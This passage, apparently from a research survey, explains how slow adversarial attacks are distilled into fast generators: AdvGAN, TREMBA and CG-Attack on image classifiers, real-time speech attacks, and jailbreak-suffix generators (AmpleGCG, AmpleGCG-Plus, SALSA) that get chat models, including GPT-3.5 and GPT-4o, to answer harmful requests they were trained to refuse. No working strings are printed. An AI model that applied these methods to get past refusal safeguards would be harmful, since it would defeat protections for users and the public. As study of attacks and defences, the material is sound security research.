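These generators transferred badly. At a middle setting of β, the success rate was 82.5% against the source model but between 7.7% and 28.9% against four other digit classifiers. One of the four had the same architecture as the source model and differed only in the random values from which its training started, yet the attack succeeded on only 15.7% of images. Much of what the generator had learned therefore applied to one particular set of parameters. (An attack counted as a success only if it produced the chosen label, so the generator may have caused other errors that these rates leave out.)

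The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls this transfer "fairly poor" and notes that Baluja and Fischer improved it by training one generator against several classifiers at once. A change that exploits a quirk of one classifier has little effect on the others, so the averaged gradient favours changes that work on all of them.

### AdvGAN and its three loss terms

Xiao and colleagues independently built a generator called AdvGAN. They borrowed its design from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. AdvGAN's generator G outputs a change G(x), which the attack adds to the image x. Its loss has three parts:

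L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

**L_adv** trains the generator to fool the source model. In the experiments, it is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of the attacker's chosen label, or zero if the chosen label is ahead. If the source model's top label is "cat" at 5 and the chosen label "dog" scores 3, L_adv is 2. Once "dog" scores higher than every other label, widening the gap does not reduce L_adv any further.

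**L_GAN** makes the result look real. Write D(x) for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is unaltered. In its standard form, the term is

L_GAN = average over x of [ log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))) ]

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this value and the generator to lower it. The generator can lower it only by producing altered images that the discriminator classifies as real. Xiao and colleagues used a variant with squared errors because it trains more stably.

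**L_hinge** keeps the change small. It equals max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c), averaged over the images, where ‖G(x)‖ is the overall size of the change and c is a limit. With c = 3, a change of size 2.5 gets no penalty and one of size 3.4 gets a penalty of 0.4. Baluja and Fischer's penalty, by contrast, pushes even small changes towards zero.

In each training step, the altered images go through the source model and the discriminator. Backpropagation carries the gradient of L back through these networks to the pixels, and from there to the generator's parameters. The source model's parameters stay fixed. After training, the generator alters each image in one forward pass. Xiao and colleagues report that it altered 1,000 images in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for a thorough search. These times exclude training.

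On handwritten digits, AdvGAN's images made the source model output the chosen label 98.3% of the time. Removing the discriminator lowered the rate to 91.1%, and also replacing the hinge with a plain size penalty lowered it to 86.2%. The discriminator apparently helped fool the source model as well as make the images look real. But Xiao and colleagues give only one figure for each version, so chance in training may explain part of the difference.

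They also attacked 100 photographs with Inception-v3, a larger classifier, as the source model and got the chosen label every time. Crowd workers who compared each altered photograph with its original picked the altered one as more realistic in 49.4% of 500 choices, about what guessing would give. This is weak evidence of what the discriminator contributed, because no pixel changed by more than 0.01 and many attacks that small would be hard to see.

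### Copying a closed target once or repeatedly

Training the generator with L_adv requires the target's gradients. A black-box target doesn't provide them, so Xiao and colleagues trained the generator against a copy of the target and compared two versions of this method.

In the static version, the attacker trains the copy only on the target's outputs for ordinary images. In the dynamic version, the attacker retrains the copy after each round of training the generator, using the target's outputs for both the original and the altered images.

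Suppose the copy labels an altered image of a cat "dog", while the target still labels it "cat". If the copy is static, the generator keeps producing such images because they lower its loss. A dynamic copy's mistake shows up in the next round of queries, and retraining the copy corrects it. DAgger corrects an imitating student in much the same way.

The table gives the share of images for which AdvGAN made the target model output the chosen label. Models A, B and C classify handwritten digits. The other two classify small colour images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes.

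| Target model | Static copy | Dynamic copy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| ResNet-32 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The static version did best on model C, whose architecture the copy shared. On the other targets, matching the target on ordinary images was not enough. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded 10% to 13% of the time with a static copy and about 80% of the time with a dynamic one.

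The generator in this attack takes its gradients from the copy, so its attacks have to transfer to the target, although Xiao and colleagues say that the method does not depend on transfer. Repeated queries make transfer easier by correcting the copy on the images the generator produces.

The paper does not report how many queries this takes. Each round needs one query per altered image, so 10,000 images and 20 rounds would take 200,000 queries. The target must also return probabilities, because the copy is trained on them.

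### Defended models and a misleading figure

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether AdvGAN's attacks transfer to classifiers protected by adversarial training. They trained the generator with full access to an undefended model, then tested it on a defended version. The attack succeeded on 5.6% to 18.7% of digits and 13.9% to 29.5% of CIFAR-10 images. Although the defences stopped most of its attacks, AdvGAN usually did better than the fast gradient sign method and a slower search.

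The paper's abstract says that AdvGAN took first place in a public contest "with 92.76% accuracy". This figure is the accuracy of a defended digit classifier under attack, not the attack's success rate, so a lower number is better for the attacker. The classifier got 7.24% of the images wrong, including any it would have got wrong without an attack. That was the best result among attacks without access to the model. With access, AdvGAN reduced the classifier's accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 91.69% for a slower search.

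### Searching the generator's input code

Dynamic copying uses its queries for training. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-Based Embedding*, argued that retraining for every new target takes too many queries to be practical. Their method, TREMBA, trains a generator once on open source models and queries the target only when attacking individual images.

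TREMBA's generator has two halves. An encoder compresses the image into a much shorter list of numbers, the code z, and a decoder turns the code into a change:

η = ε · tanh(decoder(z))

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no pixel changes by more than ε. In training, the wrong label has to score higher than the right one by a margin, because attacks with a wider margin tend to transfer better. DistFlip's attack on Perspective had no such margin.

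To attack an image, TREMBA encodes it, decodes the result and submits the altered image to the target. If the target still answers correctly, TREMBA looks for a better code and leaves the decoder as it is. It draws b random codes v₁, …, v_b around z from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, decodes and submits each one, and uses the target's scores to compute a loss L_k for each. It then moves z by a step of size s:

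z ← z − s · (1/b) · Σ L_k · (v_k − z) / σ²

The sum estimates the gradient of the loss without using the target's parameters. Suppose the code is a single number, z = 0, and σ is 0.1. If a code of 0.1 gives a loss of 2 and a code of −0.1 gives a loss of 3, the estimate is (2 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.1) / (2 × 0.01) = −5. A negative gradient means the loss falls as z increases, so the search increases z.

An attacker could apply the same formula directly to the pixel values, but a photograph has more than 100,000 of them, and most random changes to them have little effect. The decoder restricts the search to changes that resemble successful attacks on the source models.

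Huang and Zhang tested this on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to train image classifiers. They trained the generator against four source models at once, and tried to make four other models label photographs as a tench, a freshwater fish. The table gives the average number of queries, with a limit of 50,000 per image. The averages penalise attacks that failed more often than the most successful one.

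| Search | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, from scratch | 12,283 | 14,418 | 12,538 | 10,276 |
| Pixels, starting from a transferred attack | 6,854 | 8,737 | 8,627 | 9,375 |
| The same, guided by source-model gradients | 2,262 | 6,309 | 7,263 | 10,048 |
| Code of a network trained only to reproduce images | 40,195 | 39,681 | 37,628 | 39,689 |
| TREMBA | 853 | 1,206 | 1,124 | 1,210 |

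TREMBA used 88% to 93% fewer queries than a search from scratch, and 62% to 87% fewer than the best alternative on each model. It succeeded on at least 96% of the images. A short code is not enough by itself. The method in the fourth row also searches a compressed code, but its decoder learned only to reproduce ordinary images, and it succeeded less than a third of the time.

The source models included VGG-16 and ResNet-18, which are similar to two of the targets. This similarity doesn't seem to explain the reduction in queries, because DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2 had no similar source model and needed about as many queries as ResNet-34. Huang and Zhang point instead to the generator's changes, which contained patterns like fish scales. Any classifier that recognises a tench probably responds to scales, whereas the noise-like changes from an ordinary gradient attack may affect only the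 source model. One drawback is that each chosen label needs its own generator.

When any wrong label counted as success, TREMBA needed 61 to 183 queries on average. Defended models were harder to fool. Even with a source model that had been through similar adversarial training, TREMBA fooled a defended ImageNet classifier on 49.6% of images, compared with 38.8% for the best existing method.

Huang and Zhang also attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, with a limit of 500 queries. TREMBA changed the top label on nine of ten images, after an average of eight queries. A pixel search that started from a transferred attack changed seven, after an average of 114 queries. Ten images are too few to tell which attack succeeds more often, though the difference in queries is large.

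### Transferring part of an attack distribution

TREMBA begins each search from one suggested change. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) instead learns a probability distribution over changes. Unlike a generator trained on squared distance, a distribution can give high probability to two opposite changes without doing the same for their average, which is useless.

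For an image x, the distribution that Feng and colleagues aim for gives a change η a probability proportional to exp(−λ · L(η, x)), where L is the source model's attack loss and λ is a positive constant. The lower the loss, the more probable the change. They approximated this distribution with a network g that turns ordinary random noise z₀ into changes:

η = g(μ + σ · z₀; x, φ)

The parameters φ determine how the network turns noise into a change for a given image, while μ and σ shift and scale the noise before it enters the network. Training used randomly sampled changes and the source model's loss on each, which avoided running a teacher attack on every training image.

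CG-Attack copies only φ unchanged from the source models. For each image, it draws a batch of changes, submits them to the target and adjusts μ and σ towards those that worked best. Learning all of φ this way would take far too many queries, but copying μ and σ as well would tie the attack to the source models' weaknesses. The method assumes that φ is similar across models, which differ mostly in μ and σ.

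Feng and colleagues used CG-Attack against each of four CIFAR-10 classifiers, with the other three as source models. It caused an error on at least 99.9% of images, with a mean of 30 to 82 queries and a median of one. For more than half of the images, then, the attack transferred on the first attempt, without any search.

They then trained the source and target models on different classes of object, which made the task harder. CG-Attack still succeeded on at least 98.2% of images, but the median number of queries rose from one to 21 and the mean rose to between 104 and 137. Fewer attacks transferred on the first attempt, but further queries made up for most of the loss.

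The commercial test used Imagga, a service that labels photographs with tags and confidence scores. Feng and colleagues trained the network on four open ImageNet models and tried to remove the top three tags from each of 20 photographs, with a limit of 500 queries. CG-Attack succeeded on 17 photographs, with a median of 21 queries for the successful attacks. TREMBA succeeded on 13, with a median of 51, and a search without any source model succeeded on 14, with a median of 96. With only 20 photographs, the differences in success could be due to chance.

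Feng and colleagues describe this as an attack on a model with entirely different training data, but they also say that Imagga's training data is unknown. The test does show that a distribution learned from open models can help attack a commercial service that returns scores. DistFlip could not adjust to Perspective in this way.

### Image generators against per-image searches

If a service returns no scores or quickly blocks suspicious users, the attacker has to rely on transfer. Wang and colleagues compared seven generators with many attacks that search separately for each image. Every method attacked the same 1,000 images and could change each pixel by at most 16/255 of its range. The researchers tested the altered images on thirteen classifiers, five of them with defences, and counted any wrong label as a success.

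The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the average over all thirteen classifiers.

| Attack | Type | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (ten gradient-sign steps) | Search | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 27.7% |
| MI-FGSM (the same with momentum) | Search | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 38.3% |
| MEF | Search | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% | 77.5% |
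| OPS | Search | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% | 91.2% |
| FAP | Generator | 68.4% | 16.0% | 41.8% | 42.9% |
| GE-AdvGAN | Generator | 90.1% | 18.1% | 41.2% | 52.2% |
| CDTP | Generator | 99.2% | 38.3% | 42.1% | 69.6% |
| LTP | Generator | 99.8% | 53.5% | 41.1% | 75.1% |

All seven generators transferred better on average than MI-FGSM, a common baseline. The best, LTP, also beat 26 of the 27 gradient attacks in the benchmark. The exception was MEF, which looks for changes that still work when the image shifts slightly. OPS, which computes its gradients on many transformed versions of the image, did much better than any generator. An attacker who cares only about transfer would now choose a search, but a generator might still suit someone with very many images.

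The generators did worst on classifiers unlike the convolutional networks that most of this research has used. LTP fooled VGG-16 on nearly every image but a vision transformer on only about half. On the adversarially trained model, it did hardly better than I-FGSM, the weakest attack on average. Some of these successes may not be due to the attacks, because the benchmark also counts images that a classifier gets wrong without any attack.

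The conditions may not have been entirely equal. The benchmark normally uses ResNet-50 as the source model, but GE-AdvGAN succeeded on 90.1% of images against VGG-16 and only 68.1% against ResNet-50. An attack usually works best on its own source model, so this generator may have been trained on a different one. The averages also include ResNet-50, which favours attacks computed on it. Leaving out ResNet-50 lowers MEF to 75.7% and LTP to 73.0% but doesn't change their order.

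It is also hard to tell whether LTP transfers well because it is a generator or because of its loss. LTP's training pushes the source model's internal features away from those of the original image, whereas I-FGSM raises the ordinary classification loss. ILA, a per-image search in the benchmark, also increases the difference in features, but it averaged under 40%. This suggests that training on many images helps, perhaps because a generator with limited capacity learns changes that work widely. But BFA, a more recent feature-based search, reached 71.6%, so the choice of loss matters too. A closer test would run a per-image search with LTP's exact loss and source model.

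### Imitating an attack on live speech

All these image attacks can examine the whole input before they change it. An attack on live speech can't do this, because the speaker hasn't finished. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, considered an attacker who plays faint noise while someone gives a voice command. The noise can depend only on what the person has already said and can affect only what comes next:

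r_t = g(x₁, …, x_{t−d−1})

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are successive points in the recording, r_t is the noise added at time t, and d is the delay needed to compute and play it. An attacker who waits longer hears more of the command before choosing the noise, but has less of the command left to alter.

The obvious way to train such a generator is reinforcement learning, with a reward for fooling the recogniser and a penalty for loud noise, but the reward arrives only at the end of the command. Scoring each step would require running the recogniser on an incomplete command, where its output is unreliable.

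Gong and colleagues therefore used behavioural cloning, as Gil and colleagues did for DistFlip. A slow teacher attack receives a complete recording and computes noise for all of it. The student then learns to predict each piece of that noise from only the part of the recording that comes before it. One part of the student, a recurrent network, summarises the sound so far, and another part outputs the noise. The student can therefore attack sound as it arrives, which the teacher could not do at any speed because it needs the whole recording. DistFlip has no such advantage over its teacher, since HotFlip could attack any comment that DistFlip can.

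Prediction is possible because the start of a command gives some information about the rest. Suppose a command can continue in two equally likely ways, and the best noise for one is the opposite of the best noise for the other. Before the two diverge, a student trained on squared error would output the average of the two noises, which is silence. Once it has received enough audio to tell the continuations apart, it can output the right noise.

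Gong and colleagues prefer a teacher that always produces the same noise for the same recording, because a randomised search may find different noise each time and leave the student without a consistent pattern to learn. But randomised searches handle extra constraints more easily, such as the range of frequencies that a loudspeaker can produce. If the teacher uses only the recogniser's scores, the attacker doesn't need the gradients.

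Speed remains a constraint. One existing teacher attack takes about an hour per recording. The student needs only a forward pass, but even that may be too slow if it produces one point at a time. At 16,000 points per second, a network that takes 10 milliseconds per pass would have to output at least 160 points per pass to keep up. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (2021), a later attack on live speech, has to predict far enough ahead to cover the time it takes to record the sound, compute the noise and play it.

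Gong and colleagues tested the method on a convolutional network that recognises voice commands. The student performed worse than the teacher attack, which uses the whole recording. Some loss is unavoidable, because the student has to generate its noise before the rest of the command is available. It may also have copied the teacher imperfectly even where it had received enough of the recording. Training a second student with access to complete recordings would separate these causes, since any remaining gap would come from imperfect imitation.

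Compounding errors are less of a concern here than with DistFlip, because the student's input is the original speech without the noise, so a bad piece of noise doesn't lead to unfamiliar inputs later. For the same reason, the student can't detect a mistake and compensate for it later. Gong and colleagues suggest adding such a correction, and name DAgger as one way to improve on plain behavioural cloning.

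## Generators trained on attacks against language models

Researchers have also distilled attacks on chat models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. The teacher attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), is based on HotFlip. It adds a string of mostly meaningless text to a harmful request and keeps changing the string until an open model answers instead of refusing. The request itself stays readable, so a person can still see that the model should refuse it.

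GCG's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model starts its answer by agreeing to help. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for parts of the string, runs the model on a sample of them, and keeps the string with the lowest loss. In its basic form, GCG starts from scratch for every request, as HotFlip does for every comment.

### AmpleGCG

*AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) first showed that GCG discards most of the successful strings it finds. GCG's loss averages over all the words of an opening that agrees to the request, so it can be low even when the model's most likely first word begins a refusal, and the rest of the answer usually follows from that word. On 30 requests to the open model Llama-2-7B-Chat, the lowest-loss string succeeded 20% of the time. Trying every string the search had considered raised the success rate to 77%.

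Those extra successes became the training data. Liao and Sun ran the search on 445 harmful requests, kept the 318 for which it had found working strings, and trained a language model, AmpleGCG, to write such strings when given a request. AmpleGCG writes the whole string, whereas DistFlip learned one flip at a time. AmpleGCG also learned from up to 200 different strings per request, so its training did not treat one of them as the only correct answer.

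They tested AmpleGCG on 100 other requests. A request counted as a success if at least one of the strings tried on it worked.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Strings tried per request | Success rate | Time for all 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate search for each request | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
| The same, keeping every candidate | 192,000 | 16% | 122 hours |
| GCG, one search over several requests | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
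| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 6 minutes |

The first two rows understate the teacher's performance, because Liao and Sun chose 56 of the 100 requests from those on which the separate searches had failed. The third row is a fairer comparison, using a version of GCG that looks for strings that work on many requests. AmpleGCG beat it by five points with fewer tries.

The gap was wider on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 requests that cover other kinds of harm and are phrased as questions. AmpleGCG succeeded on 99% of these with 200 tries, against 80% for the 257 shared strings. AmpleGCG therefore generalises to inputs well beyond the wording of its training requests.

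Speed is a weaker argument for distillation here than it appears from the table. At the speed of the separate searches, running 445 would take about 540 hours, before any training. The shared strings took six hours to find and, like the generator, need no further search. AmpleGCG's main advantage may be variety, since developers can easily block a few shared strings once they become public. None of AmpleGCG's strings matched any of the teacher's 192,000 candidates.

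### Who decides that an attack worked

Perspective returns a number, but judging whether a chat model's answer is harmful requires reading it. Liao and Sun judged answers with a list of refusal phrases and a classifier. Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) found in *AmpleGCG-Plus* that this classifier often accepted answers that didn't refuse but contained nothing harmful. In one, the model tried to explain the meaningless string as computer code. When they required a second, stricter classifier to agree, AmpleGCG's success rate fell from 99% to 90%.

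Repeated tries make such errors more likely. If a classifier wrongly counts one harmless answer in 200 as a successful attack, 200 harmless answers have a 63% chance of including at least one false success.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail for reasons like these. It likens the problem to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. Comparing DistFlip's 42% on Perspective with AmpleGCG's 99% has the same problem, because DistFlip submitted one finished version of each comment, while AmpleGCG had 200 attempts per request.

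### What 200 tries do to a success rate

Liao and Sun trained another AmpleGCG on strings that worked against four open models at once, then tested it with 50 requests to closed models from OpenAI. They used stricter classifiers for this test and checked the successes by hand. The GCG strings in the first row came from a shared search on the same four models.

| Attack | Tries per request | GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | GPT-4 (June 2023) |
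|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG strings | 140 | 28% | 56% | 2% |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 74% | 92% | 6% |
| AmpleGCG | 400 | 80% | 98% | 12% |

Suppose each try works with the same probability p, independently of the others. All N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

success within N tries = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With N = 200, the 92% success rate on the newer GPT-3.5 implies that p, the success rate per try, is about 1.3%. The 6% on GPT-4 implies about 0.03%, or one try in 3,200. A single AmpleGCG string would therefore usually fail even on GPT-3.5. The gap between the two models is also wider per try, at a factor of about 40, than after 200 tries, at a factor of 15.

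We can use the last row to check the assumptions. If they held, doubling the tries would square the share of requests that still fail. The predicted success rates would then be 99% for the newer GPT-3.5, close to the measured 98%, and 12% for GPT-4, the same as measured. For the older GPT-3.5, the predicted rate would be 93%, but the measured rate was only 80%.

The most likely reason is that some requests are much harder than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a different attack, which repeatedly tries random variants of a request. Success on each individual request followed the formula. The average over all requests usually rose more slowly, because after many tries it depended on the few requests with a tiny chance of success per try.

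Suppose half of the requests have a 10% chance of succeeding per try and the other half 0.1%. After 100 tries, nearly all of the first half would have succeeded but only 10% of the second, or about 55% overall. The formula would give 99%, because the average chance per try is about 5%. The per-try figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are therefore only rough equivalents, and the true average for a single try could be higher.

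*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) points out that the formula with the average chance does hold if every try goes to a new, randomly chosen request. With repeated tries on the same requests, the long-run results depend on the hardest ones. In the model proposed by *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), the share of requests that have resisted every try falls exponentially if each request has at least some minimum chance of success per try, and much more slowly if some chances are arbitrarily close to zero.

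Some tries can also repeat earlier ones. When Liao and Sun sampled 1,000 strings at random from AmpleGCG, only 208 were distinct, and success levelled off at 94%. For their main results, they used a method that favours varied strings.

AmpleGCG did better than the GCG strings on all three closed models, though it had 60 more tries. By the formula, 200 tries would have raised the GCG strings' 56% to about 69%, still well below 92%. The GPT-4 results are very weak evidence, because the GCG strings succeeded on one of 50 requests (2%) and AmpleGCG on three (6%). The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, since AmpleGCG learned from separate searches and the GCG strings came from a shared one.

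Testing 50 requests with 200 strings each takes up to 10,000 messages, and the attacker has to check the answers to find which strings worked. Unlike TREMBA, which uses the target's answers to improve its codes for images, AmpleGCG doesn't use them to improve its next string.

### Better training data and a defended model

Kumar and colleagues trained an improved version, AmpleGCG-Plus, on about five million strings per generator instead of tens of thousands, and used the stricter classifier to choose the strings. With 200 tries per request, it succeeded on 12% of requests to the same GPT-4 version, 18% to GPT-4o and 24% to GPT-4o mini. These rates are only two to six percentage points above AmpleGCG's in the same test, a difference of one to three requests out of 50.

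Kumar and colleagues also found that a generator starting from a model trained on ordinary language did better than one starting from random parameters, with 96% compared with 74% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. This is surprising because the strings look nothing like ordinary language. They suggest that the earlier training helps the generator group similar requests and match them with suitable strings.

AmpleGCG-Plus failed on all 100 test requests against a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat defended with circuit breakers, which detect internal activity associated with harmful answers and divert it. When Kumar and colleagues extended the test to all 520 requests in the collection, including ones the generator had trained on, it succeeded on ten. The generator had learned from attacks on the undefended version, so these results don't show how well one trained against the defended model would do. Circuit breakers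 also make the model refuse harmless requests more often.

### SALSA

AmpleGCG generates a different set of strings for each request. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) asked whether a generator needs to see the request. They trained their generator on 1,686 strings from earlier GCG searches on three small open models and tested it only on other models.

The strings came from a collection that Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) built for *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* to study why some strings work much better than others. GCG had optimised each string for only one request, but on the model most of them came from, most strings worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

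SALSA is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress data and rebuild it. The encoder turns a string s into a probability distribution q(z | s) over short lists of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the string from a list z drawn from it. Training maximises

average of log p(s | z) − β · KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by β, penalises the encoder when its output distribution differs from a standard normal p(z). After training, the decoder can turn random samples from p(z) into new strings, taking about 0.04 seconds to generate 100.

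With 100 tries on each of 100 requests, SALSA's success rate was 96% to 100% on three open models, 99% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 45% on GPT-4o. Rajput and Subramanyam also trained AmpleGCG-Plus themselves and tested it on GPT-4o. Its success rate was 1% when it was trained on attacks against a single source model and 22% when more source models were added.

They measured success on Llama-2-13b-chat with several limits on the number of tries, which gives a more detailed test of the formula.

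| Tries per request | 1 | 15 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured success | 5% | 48% | 73% | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| Formula with p = 5% | 5% | 54% | 72% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

The formula works well up to 25 tries and then overestimates the success rate, as one would expect if a minority of requests were much harder. The table also shows that individual strings are weak, since a single SALSA string failed 19 times out of 20 on a model for which the paper's main results list a 96% success rate.

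### Did the student improve on its training strings?

Rajput and Subramanyam compared SALSA with its training strings, a comparison the DistFlip study lacks. When they sent the training strings to GPT-4o, drawing 100 at random for each request, they succeeded on 32% of requests. SALSA succeeded on 45%, which suggests that distillation did not reduce transfer and may have improved it.

The evidence for an improvement is weak, though. With 100 requests per method, a 13-point difference would arise by chance about 6% of the time, according to a standard test. Rajput and Subramanyam report a significance test only for the larger gap between SALSA and AmpleGCG-Plus. They repeated the sampling five times on Llama-2-13b-chat and found little variation, but they did not retrain the generator or repeat the GPT-4o test.

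They also argue that a generator that had only memorised its training strings could at best match random draws from them. But the training strings vary greatly in strength, so a generator that memorised them all and produced the strong ones more often would beat uniform draws without writing anything new. Counting how many of SALSA's successful strings were in the training set would show whether its success comes from memorisation.

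Rajput and Subramanyam attribute much of SALSA's success on GPT-4o to its mixture of source models. However, about three-quarters of the training strings came from one of those models, an imbalance they acknowledge, and they report no generator trained on that model's strings alone. They expect that generators of this kind will need new training strings as developers change how they train models to refuse.

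The closed targets are also old. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and none of these three papers tests a closed model released after July 2024. SALSA succeeded on every request to three more recent open models, with up to 32 billion parameters. But that is the success rate after 100 tries, so the rate per try could be low, and the paper doesn't report how often these models would have answered the same requests without an attack string.

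### A bound on the gap between student and teacher

Rajput and Subramanyam offer a mathematical reason why a student's attacks should work about as well as its teacher's. Write J(s) for the share of requests on which string s works against a given target. Let P(s) be the probability that the student produces s, and Q(s) the probability of drawing s from the training strings. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

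TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no strings in common. The bound is

| Σ P(s) · J(s) − Σ Q(s) · J(s) | ≤ TV(P, Q)

The two sums are the average success rates of a single string drawn from the student and from the training set. Their difference is the sum of (P(s) − Q(s)) · J(s), where J(s) lies between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore greatest when strings that are more frequent in the student's output than in the training set always work and all other strings never do. It then equals the student's total excess probability on those more frequent strings, which is the total variation distance.

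Suppose 90% of the student's output follows the training distribution exactly and the other 10% is new strings, so the distance is 0.1. If the training strings work 30% of the time, the bound gives the student an average success rate between 20% and 40%.

The bound is correct but isn't very informative for a student that writes mostly new strings. Q gives every string outside the training set a probability of zero, so the distance is at least the share of the student's output that is new. If 95% of SALSA's strings were new, the distance would be at least 0.95 and the bound would allow almost any difference in success. Rajput and Subramanyam don't report the distance. One could instead compare the student with the distribution of all strings GCG might produce, but 1,686 examples are far too few to estimate it.

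Repeated tries weaken the guarantee further. Over N independent tries, the success rates can differ by as much as 1 − (1 − TV)^N. Even a TV distance of 0.01, nearly perfect imitation, allows a gap of 63 percentage points after 100 tries.

The GPT-4o results satisfy the bound but do not show that the student is close to its teacher. By the formula for repeated tries, 32% and 45% correspond to about 0.4% and 0.6% per try. This gap of 0.2 percentage points is compatible with any distance above 0.002 between student and teacher.

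The bound also doesn't predict transfer, because J(s) depends on the target. If a student is at a distance of 0.1 from training strings that work 60% of the time on the source model, it will succeed 50% to 70% of the time there. On the target, it will succeed at most 10% of the time if the training strings never work, but at least 40% of the time if they work half the time. An attacker can't tell which case applies without trying the training strings on the target, and could use the same queries to test the student instead.

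## Why attacks transfer between models, and why they fail to

Even a perfect copy of a teacher attack will fail on a target that doesn't share the source model's weaknesses. To explain when two models share weaknesses, researchers have compared their gradients and the patterns they learn from data. Another, simpler possibility for text is that misspelling an insult hides it from almost any classifier.

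### Comparing two gradients

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* starts from the linear estimate of the loss. Write g_s for the gradient of the source model's loss with respect to the input and g_t for the gradient of the target's. If the change may have an overall length of at most ε, the one that raises the source's estimated loss most is a step of length ε along the source's gradient:

η = ε · g_s / ‖g_s‖

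The target's loss then rises by about η · g_t. A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g_t‖ · cos(g_s, g_t)

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a white-box attack the two gradients are identical, so the cosine is 1. For a different target model, the cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box gain that remains.

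Suppose a target with two labels gives the correct label for an image a probability of 80%, so its loss is 0.22. Let ε be 0.5 and the length of the target's gradient be 4, so that a white-box step would add 2.0 to the loss. With a cosine of 0.5, a transferred step adds 1.0, which lowers the probability to 29% and changes the predicted label. With a cosine of 0.05, it adds only 0.1, and the probability falls to 72%. A step ten times as long would also add 1.0 if the linear estimate still held, but people might then notice the change to the image.

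Swapping the source and target models can change how well an attack transfers even though the cosine stays the same, because ‖g_t‖ is the size of the target's gradient. A model with small gradients is hard to fool from any source. The paper adds another factor, the variance of the source model's loss. If retraining the source on fresh data from the same distribution would change its loss a lot, an attack on it probably exploits quirks of one training run.

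The paper tested these ideas on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The source and target models were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker made no queries. Sources with stronger regularisation (a penalty on complexity during training) produced attacks that transferred better on average, while targets with stronger regularisation were harder to fool. The cosine between two models' gradients correlated with how much of the white-box error rate a transferred attack achieved.

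The main findings also held for malware detection, which is closer to text because its inputs are discrete. Each Android app was represented as a list of 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for a certain permission, and the attack could add up to 30 features but remove none. *TextBugger*'s results on Perspective also fit the pattern, since comments altered to fool its simplest source model transferred best. This evidence is only suggestive, because complexity is not comparable across different types of model.

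For flips, the overall cosine matters less than whether both models give high scores to the same few changes. Two models could score most of the possible flips in a comment differently and still give the same flip the highest score. If Perspective represented whole words in 2019, it had no character gradient to compare with the source model's.

### Transfer between models with unrelated gradients

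In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) attacked five ImageNet classifiers using 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. They compared attacks that aimed for any wrong label with attacks that aimed for a particular one. They also computed each attack on four of the models at once and tested it on the fifth.

| Goal of the attack | Source models | Success on a model not used as a source |
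|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | One | 61% to 95% |
| Any wrong label | Four | 94% to 100% |
| A chosen label | One | 0% to 4% |
| A chosen label | Four | 11% to 46% |

Attacks aimed at a chosen label always succeeded on their own source models, so their failures on other models were entirely failures to transfer. Using four source models helped a great deal, but the highest success rates were partly due to similar architectures. Three of the five models were versions of ResNet, and the attacks did best (38% to 46%) when the target was a ResNet and the other two were among the sources. They succeeded 24% of the time on VGG-16 and 11% on GoogLeNet, neither of which closely resembled any other model in the group.

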